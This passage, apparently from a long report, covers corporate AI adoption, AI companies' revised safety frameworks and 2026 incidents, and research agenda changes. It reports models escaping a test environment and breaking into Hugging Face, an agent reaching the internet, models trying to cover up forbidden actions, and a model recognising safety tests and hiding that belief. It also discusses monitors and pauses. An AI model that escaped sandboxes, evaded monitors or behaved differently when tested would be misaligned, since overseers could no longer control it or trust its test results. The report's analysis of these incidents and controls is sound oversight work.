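Large companies use AI most, but this may not contradict Hannan and Freeman. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that by October, 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 percent of those with five to nine. A business counts as a user if AI plays a part in any of its functions, and a large business has many more functions where that could happen. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which companies have changed their core. The latest figures also aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones, because an executive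 order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question from 19 October.

Other surveys suggest much of this use is light. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

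The effects so far are small. Nine in ten of those executives reported no impact on employment or productivity over the past three years. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked companies how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7 percent answered "no change" in the winter of 2025–26, a slightly higher share than two years earlier.

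Light use could explain much of this. If each hour an executive spends with AI replaces two hours of unaided work, using it for 1.5 hours a week replaces three hours of work and saves 1.5 hours, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The company's profit will rise only if the executive does something valuable with the saved time.

### Long plans and short model generations

Corporate planning is a likely cause. IMD's *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026), an opinion article by the strategy professor Michael Yaziji, contrasts company plans that run for three to five years with AI generations that last three to nine months. At those rates, a single plan spans between four and 20 generations of AI.

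Yaziji describes a large company whose procurement team spent three months getting approval for a tool that analyses contracts. By the time the team could use it, two newer versions had come out. The same company's marketing department had asked in January for permission to use ChatGPT, was told to expect an answer in the third quarter, and used it for six months despite a company-wide ban.

The marketing example suggests that routines are not always rigid. The department had changed how it worked even though the company's rules had stayed the same. A survey of the company's head office would have recorded that the company did not use generative AI. Some of the lag in official figures may therefore be a delay in approving what staff already do, which a company can shorten without reorganising anything.

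Yaziji recommends letting each department choose its own mix of people and AI, within a few common rules on matters such as ethics and security. This is somewhat like Gilbert's separate units. Departments would buy overlapping tools and handle similar work differently, making it harder for the company as a whole to be consistent and to account for its decisions, a drawback Hannan and Freeman would have recognised. This is probably less of a problem for a marketing department than for one that handles insurance claims.

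### Rigid routines, unreliable tools or low returns

Routine rigidity would lead to wide use of AI with little effect, because companies would buy AI and then use it within their old procedures. But unreliable tools would produce the same pattern, and so would tools that work well on tasks that already cost little.

Suppose the insurer's staff take 30 minutes to write a claims letter. With AI, they take 10 minutes to produce and check a draft, but one draft in five has to be rewritten by hand, which takes the full 30 minutes. The average letter now takes 16 minutes. If every letter still waits four days for a manager's signature, customers get their answers no sooner, and the insurer gains less than it could. Keeping the old approval step is an example of routine rigidity, which a better model will not fix.

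Suppose instead that nobody has to sign the letters but staff have to rewrite half of them. The average letter then takes 25 minutes, which saves only five. This insurer needs a better model, and a reorganisation would not help. In a third company, the tool is excellent but letters make up 1 percent of costs, so neither a better model nor a reorganisation would do much for profits. All three companies could truthfully report in a survey that AI had made almost no difference.

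Better evidence would come from comparing companies that had similar tools but organised the work differently. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) provide some of this evidence in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked the answers to employment records. Many employers encouraged workers to use chatbots and trained them to do so, which increased use. But users saved only about 3 percent of their time on average, and the study ruled out effects on earnings or hours of more than 1 percent.

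This suggests low returns, since the employers were not obstructing chatbot use. The evidence is not conclusive, because encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than redesigning their work around it. The chatbots of 2024 were also far weaker than today's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, when industrial AI mostly meant systems for prediction and control in factories. Productivity and profits fell at first in businesses that adopted AI. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of them came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, provided they survived.

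These results fit Hannan and Freeman's argument better than the airline study does. Changing a core technology disrupted what older businesses already did well, and it cost them money for years before any gain. An old manufacturer that hesitated in 2017 may have been protecting routines worth keeping. The study may also overstate the long-term gains, because it could not include the growth of early adopters that had gone out of business.

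The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to affect their firms only a little more from now on. On average, they predict that over the next three years it will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. At the current pace, METR's time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time. The survey cannot show whether the executives are right that most of this ability will not reach their business, or are projecting forward from three years in which AI had little effect.

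Models improved enormously in the year to August 2026, but McKinsey found that the share of companies with some effect on profit was flat. If unreliable tools were the main obstacle, that share should have grown. This is weak evidence, because Naam's figures suggest that AI improved more slowly on everyday work than on METR's tasks, and profits can take more than a year to respond. Still, it makes rigid routines and low returns somewhat more likely explanations. A company can test cheaply for rigid routines by giving two similar offices the same tool and letting one of them change who has to approve what.

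## How AI companies revised their safety frameworks

AI companies usually learn of a capability shift before anyone else, and since 2023 several have published safety frameworks that try to set out in advance how they will respond. The companies date each revision and normally give a reason for it, so the frameworks are good evidence of whether planning ahead shortens the delay before a revision.

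### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain protections in place if its AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. Holden Karnofsky described this general form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much the same practice in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in all three company policies it compared.

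A company that follows this design goes through four steps:

1. It names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability before release, and usually during training too.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the stricter safeguards it promised.
4. If those safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back until they are.

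Agreeing on a response in advance is meant to save time on deciding, the third of the five steps of a revision. If the pensions agency's board had agreed a year earlier to shrink the programme as soon as a model passed a given test on the agency's own code, staff could have gone straight from the test to the budget.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first of these frameworks. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, it says, it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away. Language models were then little more than chat interfaces. Within two and a half years they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, so detailed ASL-4 rules written in 2023 would probably not have suited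 them.

An if-then commitment saves no time if it doesn't specify the response. The company still has to choose one, and must do so when it has the most to lose from strict safeguards. Anthropic saw this problem and promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but it later dropped that promise. In February 2026, nine months after it activated ASL-3, its higher levels were still largely undefined.

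The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar gap. It sets two thresholds in each area of risk. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development. The company did not specify which safeguards would be enough at Critical, but said it would halt further development until it had specified them. That default gives OpenAI a strong reason to define the safeguards quickly, but it also lets the company decide how strict they must be while its own work is halted.

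### What prompted each revision

| Framework | Version | Months since the last | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0, September 2023 | | |
| | 2.0, October 2024 | 13 | Lessons from the first year |
| | 2.1, March 2025 | 5.5 | Clearer thresholds for more capable models |
| | 2.2, May 2025 | 1.5 | None beyond "minor revision" |
| | 3.0, February 2026 | 9 | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, and safeguards too hard to achieve alone |
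| | 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | About 1 each | Clearer wording, outside review, revised thresholds |
| OpenAI | First version, December 2023 | | |
| | Second version, April 2025 | 16 | More detail on safeguards and how to check them |
| | Rewrite announced, August 2026 | 16 | A new capability and a security incident |
| Google DeepMind | First version, May 2024 | | |
| | Second version, February 2025 | 9 | Lessons from use and expert advice |
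| | Third version, September 2025 | 8 | Lessons from use and expert advice |

None of the companies cited a fixed review date as its reason for revising, so fixed schedules don't slow these documents as they do laws and budgets. Some gaps between revisions are still long. In 16 months, time horizons grow about 22-fold at METR's newer doubling time, and nearly fivefold even at the older one.

Most of the revisions came from trying to apply the rules. In the first year of its framework, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded in version 2.0 by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testers are worse at drawing out a model's full abilities. That concern is reasonable, but the longer interval also lets capabilities change more between rounds of tests.

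AI companies have mostly responded to new laws by writing new documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Companies may prefer separate documents because they can loosen a voluntary rule more easily than one they have filed with a regulator, or they may want to keep their own standards above the legal minimum.

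By spring 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all made their safety promises partly conditional on what their competitors did. In 2023 Anthropic expected to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

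### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

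No capability threshold triggered these measures. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the main model involved was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a general duty to reduce risks during development applied only to models rated Critical. The harm therefore came from a kind of model that OpenAI expected to be safe to train with ordinary precautions.

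OpenAI had not been monitoring that model either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then commitment depends on the company knowing what its own models can do. OpenAI was the institution best placed to notice the change in capabilities, which is the first step in revising a plan, but it failed to do so.

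The thresholds worked better in August, when OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. It acted on that uncertainty instead of waiting another 25 days for confirmation that Astra was Critical, which came on 1 September.

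OpenAI then paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. A strict reader could have expected a complete halt, because OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical model needed. The company's reading is defensible, since it had not confirmed the rating and was developing the missing standard. But in less than a month, OpenAI both set the standard and declared that it had met it.

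On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety framework. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and new monitoring used roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI told reporters that the break-in was not the only reason for the stricter rules. The dates partly support this, since the two-week pause followed the break-in but the controls on Astra followed the test results.

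The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release under the existing framework, which it had called too narrow two weeks before. The company did have new evidence from a test it had modelled on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so a good score mainly shows that Astra would not repeat a failure the company already knew about.

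A different failure occurred on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the public internet. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had set a 30-minute target for its most serious alerts, after which teams should pause the activity unless they were sure it was a false alarm. If this alert was one of those, staff took far longer than the target allowed.

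OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explains that its safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough, assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption later failed, and it is rare for a failed assumption to have been written down in the plan. OpenAI found the cause, added two independent layers of protection and resumed work 11 days after the incident.

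It also drew a wider lesson. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now handles a model from training to release:

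| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their everyday work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's own training, filters and later investigation |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The table starts well before release, which corrects the assumption that proved wrong in July. But OpenAI does not appear to have finished the new Preparedness Framework, and by early December the April 2025 version was almost 20 months old.

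OpenAI changed its practices within weeks but has taken months to revise its written safety framework. There was a good reason to delay the revision, since a version finished in August might well have relied on the network controls that failed in September. But the delay leaves outsiders without a single set of rules to hold the company to, and they may not find out if it quietly drops a practice.

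It is also unclear how much staff time OpenAI has for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 without any such emergency. It reviewed the policy's results and concluded that some of it had worked well. The ASL-3 requirement had pushed staff to build much better classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous content. The company could afford them. OpenAI had adopted a similar framework after three months, and Google DeepMind after eight. California, New York and the EU had started to require large developers to publish such frameworks.

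Anthropic's framework had run into three problems. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress. The safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels also looked unachievable for one company alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which had said that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

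Anthropic divided its policy into what it would do regardless of what other companies did and what it thought the whole industry should do. It had considered keeping its promise on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

| | Until February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest safeguards | Binding on Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry |
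| Holding back a model without adequate safeguards | Required | Depends on Anthropic's position in the race and the size of the risk |
| Plans for better safeguards | Driven by the binding levels | Public goals that Anthropic grades but need not meet |
| Reports on overall risk | One early version, in May 2025 | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of those reports | None | Required in some circumstances |

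The change in the second row caused most of the argument. *Time*, which first reported the change, wrote that Anthropic would now delay a model only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Readers found the text on this point unclear enough that Anthropic amended it in April. Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one, but this is a much weaker commitment than a requirement to pause.

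### Learning or retreat

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping model training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, defended the change at greater length. He argued that a commitment improves a company's behaviour when it is hard to meet but achievable, and his best example is the classifiers. He thought the old policy had a more mixed effect on security, and that at ASL-4 and ASL-5 it created the wrong incentives, because staff who face an impossible requirement have reason to interpret it leniently.

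His argument is stronger for coming from someone who had publicly backed the earlier approach, though he also has an interest in Anthropic's success.

Suppose four careless companies each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe and a careful one adds one, for a total of nine. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to eight. But its rivals may copy some of its safeguards, and might take more risks without its example. If each rival then adds another 0.3 points, the total rises to 9.2, so the pause has increased the risk. The break-even point is only 0.25 points per rival, so Kaplan could easily be right.

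He could just as easily be wrong, because nobody can measure these quantities, and the company estimating them wants to continue. The other four companies can make the same calculation. If each concludes that its own pause would achieve little, none will pause, however dangerous the models become.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up so gradually that no single moment sets off an alarm. Even ambiguous thresholds had led Anthropic to install safeguards in 2025. A policy of assessing overall risk every few months gives staff less to cite when they want a launch delayed.

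Anthropic had earlier drawn criticism for version 2.2 of its safety framework, which took effect on 14 May 2025. That version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later, and ryan_greenblatt pointed out at the time that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

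Version 3.0 had similar timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Anthropic published the rewrite two weeks later. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it was dealing with the risk that its models pursue goals of their own, but it published a report on that risk anyway.

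### How the new rules have worked so far

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 depends on whether openness can partly replace binding limits. Some early evidence comes from its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, which explained at length the company's reasoning about the dangers of its models and the changes it had made to two of its thresholds. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report also disclosed that the company had gone 11 months without its bioweapon classifiers on conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges in all. A company that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to disclose this lapse, which also shows that required safeguards are not always switched on.

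Outside review has led to open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact confidential material but could not stop METR from revealing that it had made redactions.

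The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. It is a useful check on Anthropic's judgement, but that delay makes it a poor way to decide whether to hold back a particular model.

The non-binding goals also have a decent, though short, record. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two, one of which was only to launch some research projects. A harder goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. In February the company had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it succeeded on 6 October. Still, none of these goals required Anthropic to delay a model, and a company that picks its own goals can avoid those that would slow it down.

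### Telling evidence from competition

A company can publish the same revised safety policy whether it has learned something new or is yielding to competitive pressure. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether it would have made the change if it had no rivals.

Anthropic's first reason would hold even without competitors, because an ambiguous threshold would still be a problem. But the natural remedy is a better test or a lower threshold, and neither requires dropping the duty to hold a model back. The third reason depends on competition, because a company with no rivals could wait for an impossible safeguard to become possible without falling behind. Competition is therefore essential to the case for version 3.0, as Kaplan more or less acknowledged, and the evidence about thresholds could not have justified the change by itself.

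Readers should judge version 3.0 more as a bet on how competitors will behave than as an improvement in the science of testing. That does not make the change wrong, because a policy that ignores rivals' behaviour could increase the danger, as in the example of the five companies.

A company that follows the evidence should tighten its rules about as often as it loosens them. Anthropic has done both. It added thresholds in March 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews. But its additions mostly concerned reporting or abilities that no model yet had. It loosened the three-month deadline, which it had just missed, the insider standard, which it was about to have to meet, and the highest safety levels, which it expected to find impossible to meet.

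Honest revisions would also cluster around rules that are about to take effect, because people discover that a rule is unworkable when they try to follow it. The longer testing interval is easier to excuse in this way than the change to the insider standard. Anthropic admitted that it had missed the testing deadline and explained what it had learned, but it gave no reason at the time for changing the insider standard.

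OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can tighten its rules in a close race. It delayed a major model, accepted a large monitoring cost and stopped its most advanced training twice in three months. But the pauses were short, one about two weeks and the other 11 days, and both followed failures in its own systems that threatened the company as well as the public. It is less clear whether OpenAI would accept a six-month delay over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

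Anthropic said it made its strictest safeguards conditional partly because governments were doing little and rivals would not follow. If that was the real reason, it should make them binding again as governments and competitors adopt similar requirements. Leaving them as recommendations even then would show that critics were right to call the change a retreat.

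## How research bodies change their agendas and rules

A research agenda is a plan based on the assumptions that certain questions deserve years of work and that certain methods can answer them. Progress in AI can make either assumption false. It can also undermine the assumptions behind academic rules, such as the assumption that someone who submits a proof understands it.

### What holds an agenda in place

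Funders usually award grants for three to five years based on a proposal that describes the methods. A researcher who drops a method halfway through has to explain the change to the funder and may have little to show in the next application.

Researchers also stay with a method because they already have the skills and tools for it. Many who study the inside of AI models spent 2023 and 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hoped that each entry would match a concept, such as a city or a lie. Training SAEs is expensive, and Google DeepMind had published a large collection of them. Staying with SAEs after such an investment may partly be a sunk-cost effect, but a team that already has the tools can also do its next study more cheaply.

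Researchers can also become attached to a method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with simpler techniques and found that the simpler ones did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They repeatedly believed promising early results, only to see the advantage vanish when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. A less patient team could have published the early results in good faith.

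### Publication delay

Journals add their own delay. In 2013 Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found that papers took an average of nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. Computer scientists mostly publish at conferences, which are faster. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, took submissions for its 2027 edition until 2 November 2026, and will announce decisions on 1 February 2027 and meet in June.

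| Route | Submission to publication or conference | Growth in time horizons at the newer doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| STOC 2027 | 7 months | About 4 times |
| Chemistry journals | 9 months | About 6 times |
| Business and economics journals | 18 months | 32 times |

These delays start only after the authors finish the work. Preprints, which authors post before review, let other researchers read a paper months earlier, but they help less when an institution will act only on reviewed evidence.

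Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) warn in *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, a paper on university teaching, that findings about particular AI tools may be obsolete before they are published. They do not count how often this happens, but it can be roughly estimated. If a generation of AI lasts three to nine months, as Yaziji puts it, a study submitted on the day a model comes out will be one to three generations behind after nine months, and two to six behind after 18. At that rate, nearly every model that is the latest when a journal article about it is submitted will have been replaced by its maker before the article is published.

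Findings that a model cannot do something, such as those from laboratory trials of biological risk, go out of date fastest. Findings about research methods tend to last longer. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from its own tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma 2, which Google had replaced with Gemma 3 two weeks earlier. The newer model's release gave little reason to doubt those results.

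### Three changes of direction

Three organisations that work on AI safety have explained publicly why they changed their agendas.

| Organisation | Main evidence | Change announced | Time between | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Slow progress, reported in December 2020 | January 2024 | 37 months | Some technical research, at first |
| Google DeepMind | Poor results from SAEs, February and March 2025 | March 2025 | About a month | SAEs as one tool among several |
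| Anthropic | A model that recognised its safety tests, September 2025, and later incidents | December 2026 | 14 months | Basic research on how models think |

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had worked for years on mathematical theory that it hoped would make advanced AI safe. In 2017 it added a mostly unpublished research programme. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on this work and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt development of AI smarter than humans. It parted with its theory team later that year.

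MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. It thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and politicians had become much more willing to listen since ChatGPT. The second reason makes the 37-month delay seem less stubborn. MIRI knew in 2020 that its plan was going badly, but it had no better one, and the political option opened up only after November 2022, about 13 months before the change.

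Google DeepMind's team moved much faster once it had evidence. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with ambitious tasks, they should already help with something useful. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity using labelled examples.

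The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector built on a single SAE entry could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs helped the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting that revealed the answer, though Smith and colleagues thought simpler methods could probably have found these too.

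The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups, including Kantamneni and colleagues in a paper published the month before, had found similar problems when they used SAEs for different purposes. Two of that paper's five authors were also on the DeepMind team, so the studies were not fully independent. But later work supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

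That result also helps explain why the evidence took so long to arrive. For much of 2024 the DeepMind team judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity using few entries, which turns out to be a poor measure of whether they find real concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team admits to "significant tactical errors" and says it would have learned much faster from practical tasks. An influential Anthropic paper made SAEs popular in October 2023, 17 months before DeepMind cut back. Linear probes were already common then, so someone could have run a similar comparison much earlier. Nearly all the delay came before the first of the five steps of a revision was complete.

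DeepMind's case is also the least connected to a capability shift. The team changed course mainly because SAEs had disappointed it, although the retrospective also mentions rapid AI progress. The team remained open to more SAE research if someone made significant progress on their main weaknesses.

Anthropic's change had more to do with its models' capabilities. Its interpretability team had aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and newer models raised more urgent problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss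 more. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

An early warning came in autumn 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision* recounts that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests fell to zero because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness inside the model, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

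The lag was shorter than the 14 months between that test and the announcement, because Lindsey describes a shift that happened over the past year. By May 2026 the team had published a replacement tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It trains one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic had already used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. Kantamneni, a lead author of the paper, had wanted SAEs to win a year earlier, so specialised skills do not always stop people from changing methods. Anthropic also continued its work on SAEs, and included new research on them in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

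These cases are a poor guide to research in general. None of the three organisations had to wait for a university grant to end or a journal to accept a paper, and their leaders could reassign staff directly. Teams that stick with a failing method also rarely publish accounts of doing so. The cases suggest that, without those constraints, a team can change direction within weeks of getting clear evidence if it has a better alternative.

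A reasonable argument against changing research agendas too readily is that important discoveries often come from long, undirected work whose use nobody could have predicted. DeepMind's team now aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and it concedes that this could make it miss some breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They respond that researchers enjoy such work and will do plenty of it anyway. This is plausible for the field as a whole, but less so if the few teams with access to the best models all move to short-term problems together.

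### New rules for submitting papers

Conferences can change rules for everyone who submits a paper, but they normally get one chance a year. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The organisers feared too many submissions, a rise in mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

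| Conference | Growth in submissions |
|---|---|
| SODA 2027 (algorithms) | 50% |
| ITCS 2027 (theory of computing) | 66% |
| STOC 2027 | About 108%, from roughly 800 to 1,665 |
| ICLR 2027 (machine learning) | 200%, from 20,000 to 60,000 |

STOC's programme committee, which has 99 members, debated the options at length and voted for these rules:

- Each author can submit at most five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
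- Authors and reviewers can use AI, but must disclose any substantial use.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* prohibit AI-generated presenters. Under these instructions, reviewers do not have to watch a paper's video, but they can reject the paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC changed its rules quickly. Its previous edition received about 800 papers, no more than the one before it, and the new rules were in force by the next deadline, a year later. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the public list reached 1,665. If every paper needs three readers and the committee does all the reading, each member now has about 50 papers instead of 24.

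Nobody knows how many papers there would have been under the old rules, but the limit of five per author cannot have done much to reduce submissions from newcomers who submit one each. The video rule is better suited to that problem. An author who understands the work can make the video in an afternoon, while someone who does not would find it much harder. The rule may also penalise a nervous speaker or one with weak English. Named submissions have a similar drawback, because reviewers may favour authors they have heard of. STOC calls all these rules experiments and plans to drop any that fail.

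Another conference, FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, has already had to reverse a rule on AI use. For 2026, it banned AI-generated text in papers and permitted AI only for help with things like grammar. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors can now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility. Conferences have good reason to act before they are certain, because a mistaken rule that lasts one edition does limited harm.

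FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is consulting researchers before it changes any rules. After a discussion at the conference's November 2026 meeting, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asked for views and proposals by 4 January 2027. FOCS normally takes submissions in the spring, so the consultation may not delay any new rules. Consultation delays a conference's rules only if it runs past the next submission deadline, in which case the delay is a full year.

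### How universities adapt their teaching

University teaching usually changes slowly. In earlier reforms of science teaching, researchers developed a method, tested it and then encouraged lecturers to adopt it. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, physicists at the University of Colorado Boulder, borrow the term "arrival technology" for something that enters classrooms before anyone has done this work. Calculators also arrived this way. New kinds came roughly ten years apart, which gave schools time to adjust, whereas an AI tool can change during a single course.

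Three of the usual assumptions about reform therefore fail, because there is no settled evidence to spread, lecturers cannot opt out when their students already use AI, and no expert can simply pass on the best practice. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein recommend small local trials, course rules that lecturers and students revise together, and investment in teaching approaches rather than particular tools.

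The last of these would mean a university needs to revise its plans less often. A course that teaches students to check an AI's physics can stay useful through several changes of model, while a five-year contract for a tutoring program may be outdated after one. But approaches also rest on assumptions about AI. The checking exercise will work less well if a model's errors become too rare or too subtle for first-year students to find.

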